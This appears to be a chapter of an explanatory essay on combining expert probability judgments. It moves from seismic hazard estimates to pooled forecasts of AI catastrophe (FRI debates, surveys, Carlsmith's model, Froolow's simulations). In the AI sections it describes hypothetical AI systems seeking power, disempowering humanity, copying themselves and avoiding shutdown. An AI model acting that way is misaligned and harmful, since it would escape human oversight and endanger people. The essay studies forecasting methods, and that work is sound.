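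Good procedure didn't make the results stable either. When Livermore tried the SSHAC method at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, the shaking with a mean rate of once in 10,000 years rose from about 0.28 g to 0.45 g. NRC's *Issue 194* attributes the rise mainly to a newly added earthquake zone in eastern Tennessee and, to a lesser extent, to a different ground-motion model. At Vogtle, the other trial plant, the mean hazard fell slightly.

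The guidance changed how analysts treat outliers. In a passage that NRC quotes, the committee defined outlier experts as those whose interpretations differ greatly from the rest of the panel's and lack good support from logic or data. The condition about logic and data is essential because a lone expert may be right. SSHAC's sponsors preferred to reduce an outlier's weight rather than insist on equal weights. NRC warns analysts not to exclude an interpretation merely because they dislike its result. AEG, an association of engineering geologists, complained more broadly that both original studies treated all the experts' opinions as equally accurate.

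### The case for the mean

The journal *Earthquake Spectra* published a debate on this in 2005. Abrahamson and Bommer defended reporting fractiles, which are quantiles of the weighted branches, such as the median. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro argued for the mean, and Musson wrote "Against Fractiles".

The simplest argument for the mean is that it gives the expected loss. Suppose shaking above the level in the two-model example would do $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is the mean rate times the damage, or $208,000 a year. Using the median rate instead gives only $10,000 a year. If a retrofit would prevent the damage for $50,000 a year, an owner who used the median would turn it down even though it costs less than the expected loss.

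The National Academies panel that reviewed the SSHAC report also argued that fractiles, including the median, depend on how the analyst divides the uncertainty between separate branches and chance variation within each model. The mean doesn't depend on that choice.

For example, suppose the two models differ over whether a nearby fault is in an active phase, and geologists know only that such faults are active a fifth of the time. One analyst gives each possibility its own branch and gets a median of 1 in 100,000. Another treats the phase as chance variation within a single model, which leaves only one branch, so the mean and median are both 1 in 4,800. Both analysts have the same knowledge and get the same mean, but their medians differ by a factor of 21.

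This is a serious objection to basing a design on the median. It is a weaker objection to publishing the spread, because a reader who knows what each branch represents can still learn from the spread.

### The case for fractiles

The main objection to the mean is its high sensitivity to the most severe model in the tree. *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies* (Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues, 2014) credits this point to Abrahamson and Bommer. In the two-model example, cutting the alarming model's weight from 0.2 to 0.1 nearly halves the mean but leaves the median unchanged, and few panels could justify choosing one of those weights over the other.

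But the median is stable here because the minority's estimate doesn't affect it. If the alarming model put the rate at 1 in 100, the mean would rise to about 1 in 500, and the median would still be 1 in 100,000. As with the flood camps, the median would also jump if the alarming model's weight passed one half. Other fractiles have the same problem. The 75% fractile is 1 in 100,000 and the 85% fractile is 1 in 1,000, so choosing between them amounts to choosing a model.

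Defenders of the mean can answer that a model with a 20% chance of being right should count for a lot if it predicts disaster. This is a good answer when the model's weight really is its probability of being right. If the weight instead reflects the model's popularity, or a compromise between two kinds of data, the mean isn't the probability required for the cost argument.

Even with sound weights, the mean can leave out something the decision depends on. The National Academies panel rejected the common view that only the mean is a proper basis for decisions. It argued, citing work by Daniele Veneziano, that the present mean is enough if nobody expects to learn much during the project's life, but that otherwise the owner should also consider how far the mean might move.

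Suppose a regulator allows a rate of up to 1 in 2,000, so the site with a mean of 1 in 4,800 passes. Suppose also that research in the next decade will show which of the two models is right. There is a 20% chance that the accepted rate will then rise to 1 in 1,000 and the owner will have to strengthen the finished plant for $100 million. Doing the work during construction would cost $10 million, which is less than the expected later cost of $20 million. If no such research is coming, the owner doesn't have this reason to spend the $10 million. The mean is the same in both cases, so the owner also needs to see each model's rate.

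The panel suggested publishing each expert's mean hazard alongside the community's mean. Each expert's mean already includes that expert's own doubts, so these means avoid the arbitrary split that affects fractiles. Readers could also see whether the experts fall into distinct groups. The panel admitted that the differences between today's experts are only a rough guide to how much the estimate may change, because evidence may prove all of them wrong.

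US regulators have used both the median and the mean. For new plants, the NRC set a reference rate of 1 in 100,000 a year using the median, based on the design earthquakes of 29 existing sites. NRC's *Issue 199* reports that preliminary results from 2004 put the rate for the same sites at 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because ground-motion models had changed. When NRC staff later estimated the risk of core damage at existing plants, they used the mean hazard curve. At the Arkansas site, the median and mean differ by a factor of four at 0.25 g, so a reader who compares a median target with a mean estimate could easily misjudge a plant's safety.

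### What studies publish now

Readers can make this comparison place by place for the 2023 US national model. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps* includes maps of the mean, the median, the ratio between them, and the mean's percentile among all the branches. It warns that a few outlying branches can dominate the mean, and probably do where the mean is far from the 50th percentile. In the two-model example, the mean lies above 80% of the weight.

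The files also show how much each choice in the tree changes the shaking that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Switching between the three regional earthquake rates changes it by an average of 20%. Switching between the five models of how the ground deforms changes it by 12%, and switching between three ways of handling prehistoric earthquake data changes it by less than 1%. One of the deformation models differs from the overall mean by 21% on average, while the other four differ by 3% to 8%.

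These percentages look small partly because they measure the shaking rather than how often it occurs. At the Arkansas site, doubling the shaking from 0.25 g to 0.5 g cuts the mean rate about fivefold. On such a curve, a 20% difference in shaking corresponds to about a 55% difference in the rate.

A narrow published range may only mean that the analysts considered few possibilities. Douglas and colleagues compared the gap between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles in hazard studies from Europe, North America and South Africa. At four Swiss nuclear plants, a Level 4 SSHAC study gave wider ranges than SHARE, a hazard model for all of Europe. The Level 4 team had more data about the sites, but it also put more effort into looking for ways its estimates could be wrong. The mean and median were far apart in the Level 4 study and generally close in SHARE.

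SHARE gave wider ranges for geologically quiet regions, where records of strong shaking are scarce, than for active ones, as one would hope. But the Italian national study had a narrower range than the European one for Messina and a wider range for Rome. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the studies may have put different amounts of effort into capturing uncertainty about where earthquakes start. They also warn that merging every expert's judgment in a Level 4 study could produce too wide a range. Readers therefore need to know what went into a tree before they take its spread as a measure of what scientists don't know.

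### Can earthquake records test the estimates?

In *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) reject the whole method. They argue that its assumptions conflict with earthquake physics and that no objective test has validated it, although governments have relied on it for almost 50 years. They cite damaging earthquakes in places that hazard maps rated as relatively safe, including Spitak in Armenia in 1988 and Tohoku in Japan in 2011.

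A low hazard rating doesn't rule out a damaging earthquake. If a map gives each of 100 separate regions a 1% chance of a damaging earthquake, we should expect an average of one region to be hit. A list of earthquakes in low-rated regions is therefore weak evidence against the maps unless we also know how many the maps predicted. But this doesn't show that the maps are right. If every model in the tree left out an earthquake of the size that struck, the mean and all the fractiles would be too low.

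Strong shaking is too rare for one site's records to show which model is right. In the two-model example, the alarming model would still have a weight of 8.5% even after 1,000 years without strong shaking.

Combining many sites gives a much stronger test. Suppose the same two models apply to 100 sites, far enough apart that one earthquake rarely affects two of them. Over 50 years, the alarming model predicts about five cases of shaking above the level, while the other predicts only about a 5% chance of any. If none occurred, the alarming model's weight would drop from 20% to about 0.2%.

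This test works on the separate models but would be misleading if applied to the mean alone. The mean rate implies about one case among the 100 sites, but exactly one case is unlikely under both models, and its weighted probability is under 5%. A map showing only the mean could therefore appear to fail whichever model was right.

Mulargia and colleagues doubt that any existing method gives reliable estimates. They consider protection against earthquakes inherently political, and want officials to take responsibility for accidents that exceed the safety criteria the officials themselves adopt. Officials would still have to choose how strong to make a building. If they see only the mean of 1 in 4,800, they won't know that the choice depends on how much they trust a model with a fifth of the weight.

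## What does a pooled probability of AI catastrophe describe?

Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes, so every published probability of one is a judgment. Earthquake engineers, by contrast, can check their models against records of weaker shaking. People who work on AI often call their own estimate "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports individual estimates from effectively zero to near certainty, and notes that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider catastrophe.

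### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about this risk and asked them to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

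Eleven participants were "skeptics". Nine of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and two were experts in a relevant field. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum, and met a member of the other camp by video every two weeks, when each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent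 31.

The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

These forecasts are more than three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since then. They are still useful here because the report lists every participant's answer, so we can compare a pooled forecast with the individual ones.

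### Ten percent or under two percent

An equal-weight linear pool of the two final medians is (0.12% + 20%) / 2, or about 10%. Pooling them by the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 1.7%, and this sixfold gap comes entirely from the choice of rule.

Nearly all of the 10% comes from the concerned camp. The skeptics' forecast is so low that the linear pool is roughly 20% times the concerned camp's weight. A weight of one quarter would give 5%, and three quarters would give 15%. The actual weight is one half because the organizers invited eleven people from each side.

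To read the 10% as a probability, we'd have to think there is an even chance that the concerned camp's 20% is right. But the typical skeptic, who forecast 0.12%, could have given that at most a 0.6% chance, since 0.6% of 20% is already 0.12%.

The flood camps left the middle of their range almost empty. These camps didn't quite do that, as the participants' final forecasts show.

| Final forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
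|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.01% to just under 0.1% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1% to just under 1% | 4 | 0 |
| 1% to just under 10% | 3 | 2 |
| 10% or more | 0 | 9 |

The pooled figures are far from either camp's typical view, but a few participants on the edges of the camps gave forecasts close to them. One member of the concerned group held exactly 10% throughout, and another participant held 9%. Nobody gave 1.7%, though the nearest forecasts were 1.1%, 2% and 2.4%.

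The table also has no trough. Grouped by factors of ten, the numbers of participants are 2, 2, 4, 5 and 9, which looks more like one lopsided group than two separate ones. The organizers had tried to create a trough by choosing skeptics who had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. People known to be in between were unlikely to be invited, so the study's division into two camps is no evidence that forecasters in general are divided that way.

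The median of all 22 forecasts is 2.2%, halfway between the highest forecast among the skeptics (2%) and the lowest among the concerned participants (2.4%). It depends heavily on who took part. Replacing two typical skeptics with two more people who forecast 20% would raise the median to 9.5%, while replacing two people who forecast 20% with two typical skeptics would lower it to about 1%.

Pooling all 22 forecasts instead of the two medians widens the gap between the rules to a factor of ten. The linear pool gives 11.9% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.2%. Two skeptics who gave one in a million account for much of this gap. If they had said one in a thousand, the geometric mean would have been 2.2%, while the linear pool would hardly have changed. One of the two described "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes" and settled on a figure "with frankly very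 little in the way of logic". Such uncertainty is reasonable for so small a number, but it makes the geometric mean hard to trust here.

### Do the camps hold different models?

The forecasts alone can't answer this, but the project also asked participants what would change their minds.

The researchers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. For the most promising ones, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and how likely they would then think a catastrophe was. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how far apart two people should expect their forecasts to be once the answer was known. Where the two disagreed about the chance of a "yes", the researchers used the geometric mean of their odds.

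The crux that would bring the camps closest together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would shrink the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

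The Forecasting Research Institute thinks that people who disagree this much are unlikely to have a single question whose answer would settle their disagreement, because if they did, they would already disagree less. But the full report contains a hypothetical counterexample. Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and Bob gives it 1%. Both think catastrophe would be 60% likely if it did. Alice therefore puts the overall chance of catastrophe at about 60% and Bob puts it at about 1%, yet the arrival of AGI would end their disagreement.

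Unlike Alice and Bob, the real camps disagreed mostly about what would happen after highly capable AI arrived. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If catastrophe requires such AI, their forecasts imply that the chance of catastrophe once it arrives is roughly 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned.

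The camps also disagreed far more about some routes to extinction than others. The concerned group's median probability that people would deliberately use AI to cause extinction by 2100 was about 18 times the skeptics', while its median for AI deliberately causing extinction was 800 times theirs. General pessimism doesn't easily explain this difference, because it should raise both estimates by a similar factor. The difference suggests that the camps disagree about whether AI systems would develop such goals and be able to carry them out.

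The two groups would also respond to different evidence. For the concerned group, the most informative question was whether the world economy would grow by about 15% in any year by 2070. The second most informative was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) would halve their own estimates of the risk. That second question was uninformative for the median skeptic. The skeptics' top question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more. Each group had eleven people, so much of the ranking is noise, although each group's top question was fairly stable when Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants.

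Both lists include a question about whether respected colleagues will change their minds. That may just mean people expect their colleagues to respond to good evidence. But if members of a camp defer to one another, their eleven forecasts contain less information than eleven independent ones.

The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Another month of debate would probably not have changed either group's starting point, since each could already summarize the other's arguments well.

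### Speed and definitions

Part of the gap nevertheless disappears when the question changes. The next table pools the camps' medians on three questions.

| AI causes... | Skeptics | Concerned | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 10% | 1.7% |
| The death of over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
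| Any of several severe outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 35% | 35% |

The severe outcomes in the last row are extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The choice of rule makes no practical difference on this question.

The first two rows differ only in what counts as a catastrophe, and the ratio between the camps falls from about 170 in the first to 32 in the second. Some skeptics could imagine AI killing most people but not the last few million in remote places. The last row changes both the definition and the deadline, so we can't tell how much each affects the ratio.

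Timing clearly matters, but it can't fully explain the difference. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. The concerned group put most of its risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, about 19 times their forecast of an existential catastrophe by then.

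Forecasts can depend on how the question is worded. One concerned participant cut their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes control but humans survive, which they put at 10%. They would not have needed to lower it if the definition had counted loss of control. A reader of FRI's summary made a similar objection. He agreed with the concerned group about very bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely. He also asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people simply chose to follow the advice of AI systems that served them well. Different answers to that question may explain some of the 405-year gap between 2045 and 2450.

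### Two peaks or a long tail?

Larger surveys should give a better idea of whether experts form two camps. FRI's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, had 169 participants. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The linear pool of these medians is 1.7% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.1%, so the choice of pooling rule matters much less here. The two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of about 8, compared with 250 at the start of the 2023 project, whose organizers had chosen participants because they disagreed.

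Some of that eightfold gap may reflect a general difference in outlook. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts were gloomier than superforecasters about every risk in the tournament, but especially about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. This only weakly supports weighting the groups equally, because accuracy on such short-term questions may be a poor guide to accuracy about 2100.

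The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 it asked them to estimate the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to this version of the question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, across the survey, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad.

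A mean three times the median shows that the answers are skewed, with a long tail of high figures, but not that they have two peaks. Suppose 60% of researchers answered 5% and the other 40% answered 33%. The median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%. Suppose instead that 20% of researchers answered 1%, 35% answered 5%, 15% answered 10%, 10% answered 20%, 10% answered 40%, 7% answered 60%, and 3% answered 85%. This group has the same median and mean but only one peak, at 5%. In both cases the share who answered 10% or more is also within the reported range, so we would need the full distribution of answers to tell them apart.

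The average also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk* put nearly the same question to people attending a public event on the subject at Harvard, and their mean answer was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question added the condition that AI development continues "unimpeded".

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives the clearest report of two camps among AI experts, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes as polarized. Field also found that many experts were skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and he thinks this helps explain the disagreement. Lack of exposure can't explain much of the disagreement in FRI's project, where the skeptics read and argued about those ideas for a median of 80 hours and hardly changed their estimates.

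The newest panels look less divided, at least between experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly surveyed computer scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters since 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, reports that both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. But FRI's two camps from 2023 may still be divided, because they too agreed that powerful AI was coming, and LEAP's experts are a much broader group than the concerned camp.

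LEAP's next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An expert unsure about the pace of progress could properly average figures like these, weighting each by the probability of its scenario. The fivefold difference shows roughly how much the forecast depends on the pace of progress. It is far smaller than the 170-fold gap between the camps of 2023, though the two surveys asked different questions.

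Other recent estimates concern events too different to pool with these. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts' mean estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. A catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 Metaculus users gave human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a mean chance of 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI.

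So the evidence for two camps is mostly in the reasons people give. Their probabilities in the surveys have a long tail of high answers, and a gap between groups appears whenever researchers recruit people from both ends of the range.

### A lower figure and an upper figure

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thinks a single probability is the wrong tool for a risk people know so little about. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes two further numbers from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. "Belief" measures the evidence that something will happen, and "plausibility" is 1 minus the evidence that it won't.

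His example is a die with one starred side, two blank sides and three unknown sides. The belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unknown sides could have stars too. A reasonable probability might be 1/3, the share of known sides that have a star.

For AI, each expert would divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability is then the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against. Lohn points out that FRI's camps could have the same Belief in catastrophe even though their initial medians differed 250-fold. Both could assign 0.05% to evidence for it, while the skeptics assigned about 50% to evidence against it and the concerned group only 0.15%, with the rest assigned to ignorance. But he doubts that this is what they meant. The concerned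 group's argument from extinct animals is evidence for catastrophe, and the skeptics' argument from slow change is evidence against it.

Lohn describes several rules for combining experts' judgments. Dempster's rule discards the cases in which the experts contradict each other and rescales the rest. Yager's rule counts those cases as ignorance. The results for the final medians of 0.12% and 20% vary greatly depending on what each camp meant by the remaining 99.88% or 80%.

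| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.02% | 20% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Logarithmic pool | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 20% | 100% |

Dempster's rule and Yager's rule are meant for experts with independent evidence. The 0.03% in the first row is below both camps' figures because the rule treats the two forecasts as separate pieces of evidence against catastrophe. But FRI's participants had largely discussed the same arguments. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who assess the same evidence, and without any ignorance that gives 1.7% again.

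Lohn calls the variety of results an important shortcoming, and warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper limits on a probability. The second row is the most informative, since a range from 0.02% to 20% at least shows that something is unsettled. But a single expert who was 20% ignorant and otherwise nearly sure there would be no catastrophe could give the same range, so readers can't tell from it whether the experts were split into two camps.

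He advises policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, and also to ask how certain they are that the catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it won't. If FRI had asked its participants these two additional questions in 2023, we would know which row of the table applies.

### The case for one number

In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, replies that such figures have no data behind them and lend scientific authority to a guess. A few lines later she gives the forecast's deadline as 2030, which shows how easily a figure can be separated from its definition.

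The best argument for a single number is that some decisions need one. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute although he was unsure how worried to be. His *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. A funder can't compare that benefit with a malaria program's using only a list of camps or a range from 0.02% to 20%.

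The linear pool is the right average for estimating how many lives a program can be expected to save. Suppose a research program would remove one hundredth of whatever risk exists, and an existential catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. The program would save an expected 98,000 or so lives if the skeptics are right and 16.4 million if the concerned are right. A funder who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right should therefore expect it to save about 8.2 million, which is the figure implied by the linear pool of 10%. The geometric mean of odds implies only 1.4 million. This argument depends on the funder actually believing that the camps are equally likely to be right, and the make-up of FRI's panel is no reason to believe that.

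Other decisions don't need a pooled probability. One of FRI's skeptics thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy as a 25% chance. If so, the camps could support the same policy without agreeing on a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey that measured views on policy directly, in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A regulator deciding whether to require safety tests may learn more from that result than from an average of the researchers' probabilities, but the funder with the malaria program still has to choose a weight for each camp.

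## What happens when a multi-step model of AI catastrophe is filled with different people's answers?

When a panel estimates the probability of each step in an AI catastrophe, pooling the answers one step at a time can produce a total far below what almost everyone on the panel believes. A funder choosing between forecasts of 0.12% and 20% might try this method hoping to avoid weighting whole models, since people who disagree about the outcome may agree about many of the steps.

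### Six steps to 5%

The best-known model of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
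|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
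| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first step looks much more likely now than it did in 2021, and setting it to 100% while leaving the other five unchanged would raise the product to 7.9%.

Carlsmith doesn't put much trust in the exact figure. His low-end and high-end answers for each step give products of about 1% and 40%, and even his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He treats the product as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For example, somebody might build such systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

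Carlsmith also warns that the number of steps can affect the answer. People hesitate to give very high probabilities, so a longer list tends to produce a lower total. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. People may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, and so treat the steps as less related than they are. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. But he chose those numbers to be consistent with the first set, so he doesn't think the check removes much of the possible bias.

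### How pooling the steps changes the total

Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps. One expert gives each step 90%, for a total of 81%, and another gives each step 10%, for a total of 1%. The average of their totals is 41%. If an analyst first averages their answers to each step, each step gets 50%, and the total is 25%.

The missing 16 percentage points are the same covariance that linked drought and instability in the aid agency's pool. As with the coin of unknown bias, the second step's chance rises from 50% to 82% if the first happens, so the chance of both is 50% × 82% = 41%.

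The 25% would be right if the steps were unrelated questions. But someone who gives low answers at every step may well have one reason for all of them, such as a belief that technology changes the world slowly.

Another method is to draw the answer to each step from a randomly chosen expert and repeat this many times. A quarter of the draws give an overall probability of 81%, and a quarter give 1%. The other half combine one answer from each expert and give 9%, which neither expert believes. The average is again 25%.

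With more steps, a larger share of the possible combinations mix different people's answers. Suppose one person gives 10% at each of six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Averaging their answers at each step and then multiplying gives 2.6%. There are 64 ways to choose one of the two people for each step, and 62 of them mix their answers. In 57 of the 64, the total is below 1%.

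### Mixing the answers of 42 people

A health economist who writes as Froolow used random draws in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest. The Future Fund, a charitable foundation, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrives, and said a figure as low as 3% would greatly change its plans.

Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's model that took the invention of AGI as given. Froolow also added a step in which nobody deliberately uses AGI to cause a catastrophe, because the essay was only about AI that escapes human control. Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations, drawing the answer to each step from a random respondent. The geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 overall probabilities was 1.6%. Pooling the answers to each step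 first and then multiplying gave 18.7%. Froolow attributed the difference to the uncertainty about each step, which is left out of the higher figure.

About half of the simulated totals were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or more. Low totals are common because a single low answer makes the total low, and no high answer can make up for it. For example, if four steps are at 60% and one is at 10%, the total is 1.3% even when the sixth is at 100%.

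In discussions with readers, Froolow gave further results from the same survey, and together they show how much depends on the method.

| What the analyst does first | What the analyst does next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pools each step by the geometric mean of odds | Multiplies the steps | 18.7% |
| Averages each step | Multiplies the steps | 9.7% |
| Multiplies each person's own answers | Averages the totals | 17.3% |
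| Multiplies each person's own answers | Takes the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Multiplies answers from random people | Averages the totals | 9.7% |
| Multiplies answers from random people | Takes the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Mixing people's answers cuts the average total from 17.3% to 9.7%, the same effect as in the two-step problem. It happens because respondents who gave high answers to some steps tended to give high answers to others. Switching from the average to the geometric mean of odds does more to lower the headline figure than mixing does. It cuts the result from 17.3% to 2.3% even when each person's answers stay together.

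Froolow also asked respondents directly for the chance of an out-of-control catastrophe. The pooled answer was 23.2%, and Froolow took its closeness to 18.7% as a sign that people's answers were consistent. A fairer comparison is with the 2.3%, which comes from multiplying each person's steps and pooling the results by the same rule as the direct answers. That is about a tenth of the direct figure, so some respondents must have given steps that multiply to far less than their own direct forecast. Either their steps or their forecasts need correcting, and it isn't obvious which.

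### Why the argument works for aliens

The method of random draws comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that we see no alien civilizations even though there seem to be many places where they could arise. Scientists had often multiplied a best guess for each factor, such as the share of planets on which life begins, and estimated that there were many civilizations. Sandberg and his coauthors instead drew a random value for each factor from the range of published estimates, to see how often the result was a universe in which we are alone.

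The blogger Scott Alexander explained their point with a coin flip. Suppose God creates 10 billion other civilizations if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The expected number is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone, so it should not surprise us to see no sign of others. The average number of other civilizations is a poor guide to the chance that any exist.

One reader of Froolow's essay objected that the total risk in a model of AI catastrophe is already a probability. If a fair coin flip decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe is 18%, the average of the two. Uncertainty about the risk is no reason to go below that average.

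The overall probability in the simulation can't be 1.6%, because the risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the draws. Even if the risk were zero in all the others, the overall probability would be at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7%.

Another reader used a game to show the problem with the geometric mean of odds. You win if two coins both land heads. The first is fair, and the second is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and you should bet as if it were 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives only 9%.

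Froolow replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining forecasts, but accepted that there was also a case for the ordinary average. However, the forecasting tests that favor the geometric mean used whole forecasts by real people, and most of the 5,000 totals aren't anyone's forecast. If each total is one possible level of risk, as Froolow's argument requires, the ordinary average is the right way to combine them.

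Hardly anyone surveyed put the risk as low as the headline figure of 1.6%, either. In a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of people working on long-term AI risk, the lowest of the 44 answers was 1.9%. Froolow agreed that almost everyone in the 2022 survey had also put the risk above 1.6%. The headline figure is also sensitive to extreme answers. It rose to about 7% when Froolow, at a reader's suggestion, dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step.

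Froolow considered correlated answers the most serious objection to the method. The survey answers were more correlated than chance would produce, mostly around one step, but merging the six steps into four hardly changed the geometric mean. This supports Froolow's claim that the result doesn't depend on having exactly six steps. However, a simulation that draws the four answers from four random people still removes the correlation between each person's answers.

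### Do half the draws mean a low-risk world?

Froolow thought the spread of the results mattered more than the 1.6%. Since about half of the results were below 3%, Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and recommended spending much more on finding out whether our world is low-risk or high-risk.

In the discussion, Froolow compared this to buying a house. A buyer hears that houses in the neighborhood have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then says that the risk is 50% if an electrician named Smith did the wiring and 1% if someone else did. The buyer should find out who did it, because a house that Smith wired needs new wiring and any other house needs very little. The flood town has the same good reason to inspect the glacial lake.

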